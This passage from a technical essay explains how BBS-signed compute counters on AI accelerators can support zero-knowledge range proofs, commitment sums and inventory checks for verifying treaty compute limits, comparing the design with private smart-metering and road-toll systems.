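With the basic BBS proof, the operator can either reveal a field or hide it. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds a third choice, committed disclosure, in which the operator shows a fresh Pedersen commitment to the field and proves that the commitment contains the signed value. Most of the draft covers signatures on messages hidden from the signer, which aren't needed here because the chip has access to its own counter.

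The idea appears at least as early as 2019, when *Anonymous credentials 2.0* (Lodder and Khovratovich) described a BBS+ credential with a separate commitment for each field that needs a further proof. Kalos and Bernstein credit the idea to a later paper, *Vision* (Lehmann, Sidorenko and Zacharakis, 2025).

The commitment uses two more fixed points, Y0 and Y1, which everyone derives by hashing, like the others. For the counter m3 and a fresh random scalar s, it is

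C = Y1·m3 + Y0·s

The operator adds a third equation to the sigma protocol it already runs for the signature. As before, k(x) is the random mask for a secret x, and z(x) is the response.

1. Commit: the operator computes T3 = Y1·k(m3) + Y0·k(s), in addition to T1 and T2. The mask k(m3) is the same one that it used in T2.
2. Challenge: the hash that produces c now also covers C, T3 and the position of the committed field.
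3. Respond: the operator computes z(s) = k(s) + s·c. It does not compute another response for m3.

The verifier takes z(m3) from the signature proof, computes T3 = Y1·z(m3) + Y0·z(s) − C·c, and checks that the hash still gives c.

Sharing z(m3) is what ties C to the signature. Suppose a cheat puts a different value m′ into C, and uses some mask k′ for it in T3. To pass the signature proof, her response must equal k(m3) + m3·c. To pass the check on C, the same response must equal k′ + m′·c. Both can be true only if

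c = (k′ − k(m3)) / (m3 − m′)

She has to choose k′ before she learns c, because T3 goes into the hash. So only one challenge out of roughly 2^255 would let her succeed.

The toy signature with counter 9 gives a numerical example. It had the mask k(m2) = 30, the challenge c = 6 and the response z(m2) = 84, all modulo 101. Now let Y1 = 11, Y0 = 13, s = 20 and k(s) = 17, and suppose that the longer hash input still gives 6. Then C = 11·9 + 13·20 = 359 ≡ 56, T3 = 11·30 + 13·17 = 551 ≡ 46, and z(s) = 17 + 20·6 = 137 ≡ 36. The verifier computes 11·84 + 13·36 − 56·6 = 1056 ≡ 46, which matches T3.

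A cheat who wants to commit to 8 instead would send C = 45. If she guessed in advance that c would be 6, she could use k′ = 36 and send T3 = 11, and the verifier would accept if her guess was right. But if the hash gave c = 7, her responses would be 93 and 56, and the verifier would get 22 instead of 11 and reject the proof.

Committed disclosure adds one point and one scalar, 80 bytes in total, to the proof. The proof for one reading grows from 336 to 416 bytes, plus a few dozen bytes that list which fields the operator has revealed and committed to. The operator must keep s secret, because C hides the counter only from people who do not know s.

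The pseudocode in version 03 of Kalos and Bernstein's draft appears to contain an indexing mistake. It looks up the mask for a committed field by the field's position in the whole record, but the list of masks covers only the fields the prover hides. In the example, the counter is at position 2 and the list has two masks, for the chip identifier and the counter, so the lookup runs past the end. In a record with more hidden fields, it could return the wrong field's mask. Honest proofs would then fail, and a dishonest operator could pass off a commitment to another hidden field as a commitment to the counter. The mistake is easy to correct, and test vectors (worked examples for checking an implementation) should expose it. Kalos and Bernstein are still revising their test vectors to include committed disclosure.

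### Splitting the number into bits

Once the verifier has C, it can accept any further proof about the number m inside it. Bormann calls these sub-proofs. The one for ranges, sigma-range, proves that l ≤ m < u for public bounds l and u. He takes the construction from the IETF draft *ARC Cryptography* (2026), now abandoned, in which Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez defined credentials that a client can use only a fixed number of times.

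A number written with k binary digits must lie between 0 and 2^k − 1. The operator therefore commits to each binary digit of m separately, proves that each one is 0 or 1, and lets the verifier check that the digits together represent m.

The limit of 10^13 is inconvenient because it lies between two powers of two. Numbers with 43 bits stop at about 8.8×10^12, and numbers with 44 bits go up to about 1.76×10^13, far over the limit. Yun and colleagues solve this by replacing the largest power of two with a smaller number. For a limit L that needs k bits, the bases are

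1, 2, 4, …, 2^(k−2) and L − 2^(k−1)

For L = 10^13, k is 44. The bases are the 43 powers of two from 1 to 2^42 and one extra base, 10^13 − 2^43 = 1,203,906,977,792. All 44 add up to 9,999,999,999,999, so no selection of them can reach the limit. Every number below the limit can still be formed, since the powers of two cover everything up to 2^43 − 1 and adding the extra base covers the rest.

Suppose C commits to the fleet's total of 9,676,800,000,000 units. The verifier can obtain C by adding the commitments to the individual readings. The operator goes through the bases from largest to smallest and subtracts each one that is no larger than the remainder. Subtracting 2^42, 2^41, the extra base, 2^40 and 2^39 leaves 226,555,813,888. The next base, 2^38, is larger than that, so its bit is 0. The operator continues in the same way down to the base 1.

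Some numbers have more than one representation, but every representation adds up to less than L, so the limit still holds. Yun and colleagues require the largest-first procedure so that all implementations produce the same representation. They also require the procedure to take the same time for every number, because otherwise someone who could time the calculation might learn some of the bits.

For each bit bⱼ, the operator makes a commitment

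Dⱼ = Y1·bⱼ + Y0·sⱼ

with a random scalar sⱼ. It chooses the last of these scalars so that all of them, multiplied by their bases, add up to the s in C. The verifier can then multiply each Dⱼ by its base, add the results and compare the sum with C. If the lower bound l is not zero, he compares it with C − Y1·l.

This check alone would not stop a cheat from putting 2 or 1,000 where a bit should be. So the operator also has to prove, for each j, that it knows scalars bⱼ, sⱼ and tⱼ that satisfy two equations:

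Dⱼ = Y1·bⱼ + Y0·sⱼ

Dⱼ = Dⱼ·bⱼ + Y0·tⱼ

An honest operator sets tⱼ = (1 − bⱼ)·sⱼ. If bⱼ is 1, tⱼ is 0 and the lower equation becomes Dⱼ = Dⱼ. If bⱼ is 0, tⱼ is sⱼ and both equations become Dⱼ = Y0·sⱼ.

To see why nothing else works, substitute the upper equation into the right-hand side of the lower one and collect the terms:

Y1·(bⱼ − bⱼ²) = Y0·(bⱼ·sⱼ + tⱼ − sⱼ)

If bⱼ − bⱼ² were not zero, the operator could divide by it and get the discrete logarithm of Y1 with respect to Y0, which nobody knows. So bⱼ·(1 − bⱼ) is zero modulo p, and since p is prime, bⱼ must be 0 or 1.

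The operator proves all these equations with one sigma protocol and one hash. Each bit has three responses, for bⱼ, sⱼ and tⱼ, and the response for bⱼ must satisfy both equations.

### A small range proof by hand

The toy commitment C = 56 holds the counter 9 with s = 20. If the limit is 11, the proof needs four bits, with bases 1, 2, 4 and 11 − 8 = 3, which add up to 10. The operator takes the largest bases first and writes 9 as 4 + 3 + 2. It picks the random scalars 5, 7 and 2 for these three bits. The scalar for the remaining bit, whose base is 1, must then be 20 − (4·5 + 3·7 + 2·2) = −25, or 76 modulo 101.

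| Base | Bit | Random scalar | Commitment D | Base × D (mod 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 + 13·5 ≡ 76 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 + 13·7 ≡ 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 + 13·2 ≡ 37 | 74 |
| 1 | 0 | 76 | 13·76 ≡ 79 | 79 |

The right-hand column adds up to 157, which is 56 modulo 101 and equals C. Some values, such as 3, have two representations, since the operator could write 3 as 3 or as 2 + 1. A counter of 11 has none, because the operator would need to use some base twice.

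### How large the numbers may be

Bormann allows a difference of at most 2^64 between the two bounds. He chose this maximum to accommodate timestamps, and a deployment may raise it. The fleet limit fits easily when counted in units of 10^12 operations, but counted in single operations it would be 10^25, which needs 84 bits and exceeds the maximum. This is another reason to have the chip count in large units.

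The proof is quite long. Bormann has not yet defined its byte encoding, so its size can only be estimated. In Yun and colleagues' layout, each bit takes one point and three scalars, and the whole proof has one challenge. With 48-byte points and 32-byte scalars, a proof for k bits takes 144k + 32 bytes, which is 6,368 bytes for 44 bits. The verifier could calculate one of the bit commitments from C and the others, so an optimized format might omit it and save 48 bytes.

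Bormann's container would lengthen the 6,368-byte proof further, to about 11.4 kilobytes. He encodes the proof as text, puts it in a JSON object (a common text format for structured data), and then encodes the whole object as text again. Each encoding adds a third. That hardly matters for one proof about a whole fleet, but a separate 30-bit proof for each of 10,000 readings would take about 44 megabytes before any text encoding.

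Bormann defines the range sub-proof only for one committed field in one record. A proof about the fleet's total would need an extra rule specifying which commitments the verifier must add together. Bormann expects the details of the sub-proofs to change significantly. A revised draft, IETF's *JWP-BBS* (2026), followed in July.

### A shorter proof on the same commitment

Lodder and Khovratovich instead chose the Bulletproof, a range proof that Bünz, Bootle and colleagues published in 2017. It can use the same commitment C and relies on the same discrete logarithm problem, but its length grows much more slowly with the number of bits.

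The operator makes one commitment to the entire list of bits, using a different fixed point for each position, instead of committing to each bit separately. The proof must show that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the bits are the committed number written in binary. Random challenges derived from hashes combine these conditions into one equation about the inner product of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

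The operator proves this equation by repeatedly halving both lists, which makes the proof shorter than sending the full lists in disguised form. In each round, it sends two points, receives a challenge, and uses the challenge to merge the left half of each list with the right half. After six rounds, a list of 64 entries has shrunk to one number. The operator reveals the final number from each list, and the verifier checks that the two numbers fit the points he has received.

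The six rounds use 12 points, and the rest of the proof consists of four points and five scalars. On the curve BLS12-381, the whole proof takes 928 bytes, less than a sixth of the estimate for sigma-range.

Bulletproofs prove ranges from 0 up to a power of two, so the operator needs a small trick for a limit of 10^13. It proves that

w = 10^13 − 1 − m

lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1. The verifier can compute a commitment to w himself, as Y1·(10^13 − 1) − C. If m were at or over the limit, w would be negative. Modulo p, a slightly negative number is an enormous positive one, and the proof would fail.

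This shows only that m is below the limit, so a negative m could also pass. The one-sided proof is enough here because a working counter is never negative and the sum of 10,000 64-bit counters is far too small to wrap around p. For credentials in general, Lodder and Khovratovich run two Bulletproofs, one for each side of the range. Combining the two into a single 64-bit proof would take 1,024 bytes.

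### Letting the verifier sign the digits

In 2008, Camenisch, Chaabouni and shelat published a method that has the verifier do some of the work in advance. The verifier picks a secret key x and signs every possible digit d from 0 to u − 1:

A_d = P·1/(x + d)

where P is a fixed point. This has the same form as the last step of a BBS signature. The verifier publishes all u signatures as a table.

To prove a range, the operator writes its number in base u and looks up the verifier's signature on each digit d in the table. It disguises each signature A_d by multiplying it by a fresh random scalar v, and sends the result, V = A_d·v. Then it uses a sigma protocol to prove that it knows d and v for each V, and that the digits make up the committed number. The table has signatures only for valid digits, so the operator would have to forge a signature to use any other value.

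A larger table makes the proof shorter. A 44-bit number has 11 digits with u = 16 and four with u = 2,048, but the operator has to download the larger table, about 98 kilobytes, once. As with Bulletproofs, the operator applies the method to 10^13 − 1 − m because the limit is not a power of the base.

The following figures are estimates, based on the number of points and scalars in each proof on BLS12-381. They exclude the 416-byte signature proof for each reading.

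| Range proof for a limit of 10^13 | Proof (bytes) | Table of signatures (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-range, 44 bits | 6,368 | none |
| Bulletproof, 64 bits | 928 | none |
| Signed digits, u = 16 | 1,296 | 768 |
| Signed digits, u = 2,048 | 512 | 98,304 |

Signed digits give the shortest proof here, but they are less suitable for international verification. Anyone who knows the signing key x can sign a false digit, so the proof convinces only people who are sure that the operator does not know x. If an American company used a table from the US government, a Chinese inspector would have to suspect that the company also had the key. Each state would therefore need its own table and its own proof, whereas a single Bulletproof or sigma-range proof can convince everyone.

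The choice between those two is mostly a tradeoff between length and simplicity. Sigma-range uses the same kind of equations as the BBS proof, so developers who have implemented one have most of the code for the other. A difference of about five kilobytes seems unimportant if the operator sends only one range proof a month.

Each of these proofs gives only a yes-or-no answer, but many answers together can reveal a lot. A regulator who was free to choose new limits could find the fleet's exact total with 44 questions, by halving the remaining interval each time. If the operator refused to answer, that might also reveal something. The rules therefore need to fix the limits in advance.

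### Equality, inequality and membership

A range proof makes sense only for a field that the chip signed as a number. Proofs of equality, inequality and set membership don't depend on order, so they also work on hashed fields such as the firmware measurement.

Equality could stop an operator from telling different people different things. Suppose the operator has given a customer a commitment to a chip's counter, and now sends the regulator a proof about the same reading. Bormann's equality sub-proof shows that two commitments, C and C′, hold the same number without revealing it. The operator proves that it knows m, s and s′ such that

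C = Y1·m + Y0·s

C′ = Y1·m + Y0·s′

with one shared response for m. The proof has four scalars, so it should take about 128 bytes, although Bormann has not defined this format either. Both commitments have to use the same fixed points. If the two hidden fields are in the same BBS proof, the operator doesn't even need commitments. Lodder and Khovratovich simply give equal fields the same mask, so that they also have the same response.

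Inequality could show that a chip did not run a firmware version with a known fault, without revealing the version that it did run. Let a be the scalar for the faulty version and m4 the signed one. The verifier subtracts Y1·a from the commitment to m4, which leaves a commitment E to the difference m4 − a. The operator must show that this difference is not zero. Lodder and Khovratovich use a Bulletproof for this, but a sigma protocol is enough. The operator proves that it knows v and t such that

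Y1 = E·v + Y0·t

If m4 − a is not zero, the operator can take v = 1/(m4 − a) and choose t to cancel the random part of E. If it is zero, E is a multiple of Y0, and a solution would reveal the discrete logarithm of Y1. This proof consists of two responses and a challenge, which take 96 bytes in total.

Set membership is more useful when the regulator has a list of approved versions. The regulator could sign each of, for example, 50 firmware measurements using the method of Camenisch, Chaabouni and shelat. The operator would prove that it has a signature on the measurement in its commitment, and the proof would be about 176 bytes however long the list is. Looker and colleagues also mention the reverse, proving that a hidden identifier is not on a list of revoked ones. A regulator could use that to exclude readings from chips reported stolen.

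Without signatures from the verifier, Lodder and Khovratovich prove that a hidden value is on a list. For a short list, the prover makes a row of bits with a 1 at the position of the hidden value and zeros everywhere else. For a long list, they use a Merkle tree, in which repeated hashing reduces all the entries to one short value. The prover shows that hashing its hidden entry with a few other values gives that short value.

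### In what sense this needs no circuit

In a general-purpose proof, somebody first has to translate the whole computation into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For an ordinary signature, the circuit has to include the hash function and all the arithmetic of the signature check. The proof of a limit on a BBS-signed counter avoids this because all its secret numbers appear in equations of one simple form:

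known point = known point · secret + known point · secret + …

Such equations are linear in the secrets, and a sigma protocol can prove any number of them together. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) describes a general method for these equations, with Pedersen commitments and range proofs among its examples.

The condition that a bit b is 0 or 1 contains b², but the range proof can express it in linear form by multiplying the secret b by the public point Dⱼ, which already contains b. The BBS proof likewise multiplies the secret e by the public point Abar. The hash and the pairings are not linear, but they are computed in public. The operator and the verifier both compute the challenge hash from values that the verifier can see or recompute, and the verifier computes the pairings from points in the proof. The operator therefore never has to prove anything about the inside of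 a hash or a pairing.

Bulletproofs use one equation that isn't linear, because the inner product multiplies two secret lists. But the range version has that equation built in, so the operator doesn't have to write a circuit for it.

This advantage applies only to conditions for which somebody has found suitable equations. A Merkle tree uses a hash function, so Lodder and Khovratovich need a circuit to prove membership in one. Bormann's format also includes a sub-proof that a device signed the regulator's nonce with an ordinary ECDSA key, without revealing the key. This requires checking an ECDSA signature in zero knowledge, on a different elliptic curve, and he has not yet chosen a method.

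## Adding up readings over time and across chips

Since a compute limit applies to the whole fleet, the operator makes a committed disclosure of the counter in every reading, and the regulator adds up the commitments:

C = C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₀₀₀₀

The operator chose all 10,000 random scalars, so it knows their sum and can make one range proof on C to show that the total is below 10^13 units.

The toy commitment from the range-proof example, 56, holds the counter 9 with the random scalar 20. A second reading has the counter 14 and the random scalar 33. With the same fixed points, Y1 = 11 and Y0 = 13, its commitment is 11·14 + 13·33 = 583 ≡ 78 (mod 101). The regulator adds 56 and 78 and gets 33 modulo 101. A direct commitment to the total count, 23, with the sum of the random scalars, 53, gives the same result, because 11·23 + 13·53 = 942 ≡ 33 (mod 101).

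An operator willing to reveal its exact total can skip the range proof. It sends the total and the sum of the random scalars, and the regulator checks that they give C, while the individual counters stay hidden.

### The size of a fleet's proof

At 416 bytes per reading, 10,000 readings take 4.16 megabytes. The range proof adds only 928 bytes as a Bulletproof or 6,368 bytes as a sigma-range proof, so nearly all the data comes from the signature proofs.

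The operator can save about a quarter of this by making one large proof with a single challenge c for all the chips. It then needs only one commitment, to the total M:

C = Y1·M + Y0·s

The response for chip i's counter is its mask plus mᵢ·c. Since every chip has the same c, the 10,000 responses add up to the sum of the masks plus M·c, which is the response the operator needs to prove that C holds M. The regulator adds the responses and checks C against the result. Orrù and Yun's general method covers such a proof because the total is linear in the hidden counters.

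A combined proof leaves out each chip's commitment, the response for its random scalar, and its separate challenge, so a reading takes 304 bytes and the fleet takes 3.04 megabytes. But one faulty reading invalidates the entire proof, and the regulator can't regroup the readings later, for example by data centre. The BBS drafts don't define this kind of proof.

Commitments can also be added across time periods. A training run could use 9.7×10^24 operations in each of three periods, staying under 10^25 each time but reaching 2.9×10^25 in total. To catch this, the regulator can keep each period's summed commitment, which is 48 bytes long, and require a range proof on the total for every three consecutive periods.

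Adding readings across companies is harder. Ansari points out that a customer can split its computing among several cloud providers. The regulator can add the providers' commitments, but only someone who knows the combined total and random scalar can make an ordinary range proof. The providers would have to share these numbers with the customer or another party they trust.

### Why the total cannot wrap around

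The sum of 10,000 64-bit counters is less than 2^78. Since p is nearly 2^255, it would take more than 2^190 chips for the total to reach p and wrap around.

This argument assumes that chips sign only real counter values. A reading of p − 9×10^12 would count as −9×10^12 units in the sum, cancelling almost all of the fleet's work in the example. An honest meter can't produce this reading because it doesn't fit into 64 bits, but an operator that had extracted one chip's key could sign it.

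*PrETP* (Balasch, Rial and colleagues, 2010) deals with the same trick in a road toll system. Drivers can tamper with the in-car unit that calculates the toll, and one hidden negative price could lower the whole bill. Random roadside checks would very probably miss it, so the unit has to prove that every hidden price is on the toll company's price list.

For compute counters, the operator could prove that every counter is between 0 and 2^64 − 1. Separate Bulletproofs would take 9.28 megabytes, but one Bulletproof can cover all the counters. Padding the list to 16,384 entries of 64 bits gives 2^20 bits, or about a million, so the proof takes 20 rounds of halving instead of six and is 2,272 bytes long. It requires a separate commitment for each chip, and the operator's server has to process all of the bits. The proof seems well worth its size because, if every chip has its own key, an operator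 with one stolen key could still claim that this chip did nothing but could not cancel the work of the others.

### Checking 10,000 proofs together

The pairing check for one reading is h(Abar, W) = h(Bbar, BP2), so checking the readings separately takes 20,000 pairings. If all the chips share one public key W, the regulator can combine the checks. After it has received all the proofs, it picks a random multiplier ρᵢ for each reading and tests

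h(ρ₁·Abar₁ + ρ₂·Abar₂ + …, W) = h(ρ₁·Bbar₁ + ρ₂·Bbar₂ + …, BP2)

This takes two pairings for the whole fleet.

The random multipliers stop errors from cancelling out. In the toy version with SK = 7, the pairs (70, 86) and (20, 39) are both valid, because 70·7 ≡ 86 and 20·7 ≡ 39 modulo 101. Suppose a cheat changes them to (70, 87) and (20, 38). Both pairs are now wrong, but their sums are still 90 and 24, and 90·7 ≡ 24, so they pass the check. With the multipliers 2 and 5, the sums become 38 and 61. Since 38·7 ≡ 64, not 61, the regulator rejects the pairs. With random 128-bit multipliers, false pairs pass with a probability of about 1 in 2^128.

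If every chip has its own key Wᵢ, the terms on the left no longer combine into one pairing. The regulator computes one pairing h(ρᵢ·Abarᵢ, Wᵢ) for each chip, multiplies the results, and compares the product with the single pairing on the right. The check takes one more pairing than there are different keys, so 10,000 chips take 10,001 pairings.

For a monthly check, the choice between shared and separate keys should depend on security and privacy rather than on the number of pairings. A pairing takes around a millisecond on a modern processor, so even 20,000 should take well under a minute. The regulator also has to recompute T1, T2 and T3 for every reading, which takes about ten point multiplications. Batching doesn't remove this work because these values go into the hash.

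The prototype of *SpexPay*, the pay-as-you-go system for radio spectrum, takes 45.9 milliseconds to make a proof about two BBS+ credentials and 84.6 milliseconds to check it. If each chip's proof took the same time, one computer would need roughly eight minutes to make the fleet's proofs and another 14 minutes to check them.

### Measuring use between two readings

So far, each reading has covered only the operations in its own period. If the chip uses a monotonic counter, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, each reading gives the lifetime total instead, and the operator has to prove the difference between two readings.

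Suppose a chip has run at full speed for 25 periods. Its opening reading is 24,192,000,000 units, and its closing reading 28 days later is 25,159,680,000. The operator wants to give the regulator a commitment to the difference, 967,680,000, without revealing either count or the chip's identifier. It can do so as follows:

1. The operator makes a BBS proof for each reading, revealing the reporting period and committing to the counter.
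2. It uses the same random mask for the hidden chip identifier in both proofs.
3. It hashes both proofs into one challenge c, so that a single response for the identifier serves both.
4. The regulator subtracts the opening commitment from the closing one.

The shared response proves the identifiers are equal, for the same reason that a shared response ties a commitment to a signed field. Without this proof, a cheat could subtract an old chip's high opening count from a new chip's low closing count. *SpexPay* uses the same method to prove that a licence from a regulator and a contract from a phone company belong to the same hidden device. If every chip has its own key, this proof is unnecessary because the regulator can see that both readings verify under the same key.

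Subtraction works like addition. If the toy readings 9 and 14 came from one chip, the regulator would compute 78 − 56 = 22, which is a commitment to the difference, 5, with random scalar 13 (11·5 + 13·13 = 224 ≡ 22).

A pair of proofs takes 768 bytes, which is 7.68 megabytes for the fleet. The operator can send less data if the set of chips stays the same. The fleet's use is the sum of all closing counts minus the sum of all opening counts, however they are paired. The regulator already has last period's sum, so the operator only needs to send the new readings, at 416 bytes each.

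This shortcut makes missing chips more dangerous. If the operator left the example chip out of the closing sum, the total would fall by 25,159,680,000 units, which is as much work as 26 chips do in a month. Leaving the chip out would hide only its own work if the operator had to match the readings in pairs.

Chips also break, and a broken chip cannot sign a closing reading. The rules could count it as if it had worked at its maximum speed since its last reading. This would be slightly unfair to the operator, but otherwise operators could easily hide work by claiming that a chip broke.

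### Resets and old readings

A counter that returns to zero can also produce a negative difference. If the example chip lost its count at the start of the period and then ran for 28 days, its closing reading would be 967,680,000 units. The difference would be −23,224,320,000, which would cancel the monthly work of 24 other chips.

A range proof on each difference would catch this, but a range proof on the fleet's total might not. Alternatively, the chip could sign the number of counter resets as a sixth field, and the operator would prove that this number is the same in both readings. Before a permitted reset, such as one at licence renewal, the chip would sign a final reading. The operator would then prove the use before and after the reset separately.

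The signed reporting period stops the operator from submitting last month's reading again, but the chip needs a reliable source for the current date. If it took the date from the operator's server, the operator could request the reading for period 12 on the first day of that period. The work of the other 27 days would then appear a month late if the chip uses a lifetime counter, and might never appear in any reading if the counter restarts each period.

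To prevent this, the regulator could publish an unpredictable number at the end of each period, and the chip could include it in the signed header. The chip cannot have signed a reading with that number before the period ended. If it signs a few hours late, the reading from a lifetime counter includes some of the next period's work, but subtracting this reading from the next one keeps that work from being counted twice.

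In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, Rial and Danezis (2010) consider a related problem with electricity meters that sign each interval's consumption separately. Their meter numbers its readings so that the electricity company notices any gaps. The customer could still leave out the last readings if the company doesn't know how many to expect, so Rial and Danezis suggest that the meter also sign the number of readings at the end of the billing period. With a chip's lifetime counter, gaps in the middle are harmless because every later reading includes the earlier work.

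### Missing chips and repeated chips

No signature scheme can reveal that a chip is missing. If an operator has 20,000 chips and submits valid proofs for only 10,000, every proof will verify, but the total will leave out half the chips. The regulator needs an inventory from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a registry of chips.

Counting a chip twice normally raises the total, so an operator trying to stay below a limit would do so only to leave out a busier chip. The regulator therefore has to check that there are enough readings and that they come from different chips. If the operator reveals the chip identifiers, or if every chip has its own key, the regulator can check the identifiers or keys against the inventory. If the chips share a key and the operator hides the identifiers, the regulator needs a pseudonym that exposes repeats, such as the one proposed in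 *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026).

If the regulator has a full list of the operator's chips, hiding their identifiers protects very little, because the regulator knows that every chip on the list must report, and the fresh commitments hide the counters even when the identifiers are visible. Without a list, hidden identifiers protect more, but the regulator can't tell whether the total is complete. Hidden identifiers seem most useful if a separate body keeps the list and tells the regulator only how many chips to expect.

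The regulator can check an operator's inventory by inspecting chips. Suppose the operator has 10,500 chips and reports 10,000. An inspector who picks 60 of the installed chips at random and checks them against the report has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the operator left out. For each chip picked, the operator would reveal the identifier belonging to one of the submitted commitments, but not the counter. The inspector should pick the chips after the operator has submitted its proofs. Otherwise, the operator could make sure to report those chips and leave out others.

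The toll system in *PrETP* relies on similar spot checks. If a roadside camera has photographed a car, the unit in the car must open the commitment for that place and time. *The Phantom Tollbooth* (Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues, 2011) found that these checks show drivers where the cameras are, and that drivers who share this information can avoid paying on other roads. A chip operator can learn where the inspectors went without colluding with anyone, so the inspectors should choose a new random sample each time. Random sampling also works only in buildings the inspectors know about.

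### How private electricity meters work

The closest worked precedents are from electricity metering, where the company needs frequent readings if the price changes during the day.

In the main design by Rial and Danezis, the meter commits to each interval's consumption and signs the commitment and the reading's number with an ordinary signature. The customer's computer also receives the consumption and the random scalars. If the prices depend only on the time of day, the company multiplies each commitment by the price for its interval and adds the results, which gives a commitment to the bill. The customer reveals the bill and the combined random scalar, and the company checks them against this commitment, so the customer needs no zero-knowledge proof.

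*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* describes nearly the same calculation. A small device between the meter and the company removes the readings and forwards only the signed commitments, the bill and the combined random scalar. The meter also signs the number of the first interval, so the company knows which prices to use.

The same multiplication could weight different kinds of compute. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, and the chip had a separate counter for each, the regulator could multiply the commitment to the 16-bit count by 2 before adding it to the 8-bit one. The limit would then be in units of 8-bit operations.

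Some electricity prices depend on consumption, for example when power costs more above a certain amount. The company must not see which price applies, because that would reveal something about the consumption. In the general protocol of Rial and Danezis, the company signs every line of its price list with a Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature. The customer proves in zero knowledge that the bill uses the right line for each reading. With 1,024-bit keys, checking this takes the company about 2,000 times as long as checking in the simple protocol.

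The meter has little to compute in either case. According to OWASP's slides on these protocols, *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), even 8-bit microcontrollers can do the work in the time allowed. A security processor beside an accelerator should easily be able to make one commitment a month.

### Does the compute counter need BBS for this?

These meters add hidden readings without BBS, and an accelerator could do the same. The chip would commit to its counter and sign the commitment with an ordinary 64-byte signature. The commitment and signature together take 112 bytes, so the fleet's readings take 1.12 megabytes plus the revealed fields and one range proof. The regulator doesn't have to compute any pairings.

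BBS has two main advantages over the ordinary signature and commitment. It lets the operator hide the chip identifier, whereas the ordinary signature and commitment look the same every time the operator shows them. It also requires less trust in the chip. Rial and Danezis note that an electricity company that supplies the meters could choose the starting values of their random number generators, so it would know all the random scalars and could open every commitment.

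They describe a variant that prevents this, in which the meter signs the plain readings. The customer then makes the commitments and proves possession of the meter's signatures. BBS works the same way for the compute counter. This could matter to a company that runs foreign chips and suspects that the manufacturer works with the regulator.

The operator could also give the chip a random scalar to use in its commitment. This solves most of the problem, because the commitment fixes the counter no matter who chooses the scalar. However, an ordinary signature scheme such as ECDSA also needs a random number, and a malicious chip could choose that number to hide information in the signature. A BBS proof, by contrast, never shows the regulator the chip's signature.

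Signed commitments seem the better choice when a domestic regulator has a complete inventory and the operator trusts its chips. The case for BBS is stronger if the operator distrusts the chips or has a good reason to hide which ones are reporting.

### Tolls and radio spectrum

*PrETP* has no trusted meter. The unit in the car divides each trip into segments, commits to the toll for each one, and proves that the toll is on the signed price list. The commitments add up to the monthly bill. The number of segments reveals roughly how far the car has driven, so Balasch and colleagues suggest adding dummy segments priced at zero. The number of readings similarly reveals the size of a chip fleet, but dummy readings would make it harder for the regulator to compare that number with an inventory.

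*SpexPay* is the only one of these systems that uses BBS+, but it records the amount of use with a hash chain instead of a BBS+ signature. The user's device picks a random value and hashes it repeatedly to make the chain, which has up to 300 links. It registers the end of the chain in advance, then releases one earlier link every five minutes while it uses the spectrum. Nobody can calculate the next link from those already released, so the latest link proves how many intervals the user has paid for. The company that manages the spectrum sees this number, whereas the compute counter has to keep its total hidden.

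This table compares the systems' measured performance. The electricity and toll figures are for 1,024-bit keys, which are too short by today's standards, and the systems ran on very different computers.

| System | What the user shows | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rial and Danezis, simple prices | The bill and a combined random scalar | 125 kilobytes for 1,000 readings; 11 milliseconds to check |
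| Rial and Danezis, hidden prices | A zero-knowledge proof for each reading | 6.6 megabytes for 1,000 readings; 24 seconds to check |
| *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* | The bill and a combined random scalar | 27 kilobytes for 96 readings; 126 milliseconds to make the commitments, 9 to check the bill |
| Balasch and colleagues | Each hidden toll is on the price list | About 1.5 kilobytes per kilometre; 7 seconds to make on a microcontroller, 10.5 milliseconds to check |
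| *SpexPay* | Two credentials name the same hidden device | 857 bytes; 45.9 milliseconds to make, 84.6 to check |

The main designs for electricity metering have one meter per customer. A later paper by Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss models a user who receives readings from several meters, which is closer to the case of an operator with many chips.

### Where accelerators differ from electricity meters

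The comparison holds for the basic arrangement. A device that the authority trusts sits on the premises of someone with a reason to lie. It signs small numbers at regular intervals, and an ordinary computer does the remaining computation. The authority needs only the sum of these readings.

The biggest difference is that a household normally gets all its electricity through the meter, whereas an accelerator can compute without a working meter, and an operator can buy chips that aren't on any list. Power consumption may provide a partial check. Ansari notes that large sites already have power meters, and that inspectors could estimate a site's operations from its power consumption. Inspectors couldn't tell AI training from a climate simulation using power data alone, but they would have reason to visit a site that uses twice as much power as its reported chips could need.

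In *SpexPay*, a user who stops releasing links loses access to the spectrum, which also discourages omissions. Similarly, a chip could stop working unless it received a new licence each month, which the regulator would issue only after receiving the chip's reading. An operator could then no longer leave out a chip and keep using it. The chips would have to enforce the licence as well as count operations, and older chips without this mechanism would be unaffected.

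The consequences of cheating also differ. Rial and Danezis describe the key in an electricity meter as low-value, because stealing it affects only that meter. An electricity company can tolerate a few dishonest customers as long as most pay. Under a treaty that bans training runs above 10^25 operations, the violation could consist of a single hidden run.

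## Camenisch–Lysyanskaya, Pointcheval–Sanders and secret-key alternatives

The sums and range proofs described so far need a signature on plain numbers and an efficient way to prove possession of it. BBS provides both, as do several other schemes with different requirements for the chip and the verifier. The oldest uses RSA arithmetic instead of elliptic curves. Some newer ones avoid pairings by giving the verifier the chip's secret key.

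### The RSA-based signature

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols* (2002), wanted a signature that suits zero-knowledge proofs, because general-purpose proofs were too expensive to be practical. In their scheme, the chip picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n, along with three squares modulo n, called a, b and c. A signature on a number m consists of e, s and v, where

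v^e = a^m · b^s · c (mod n)

For each signature, the chip picks a random prime e and a random number s, then computes v. Anyone can compute the right-hand side, but nobody knows how to take its e-th root without the factors of n. To sign five fields, the chip replaces a^m with a₁^m₁ · … · a₅^m₅.

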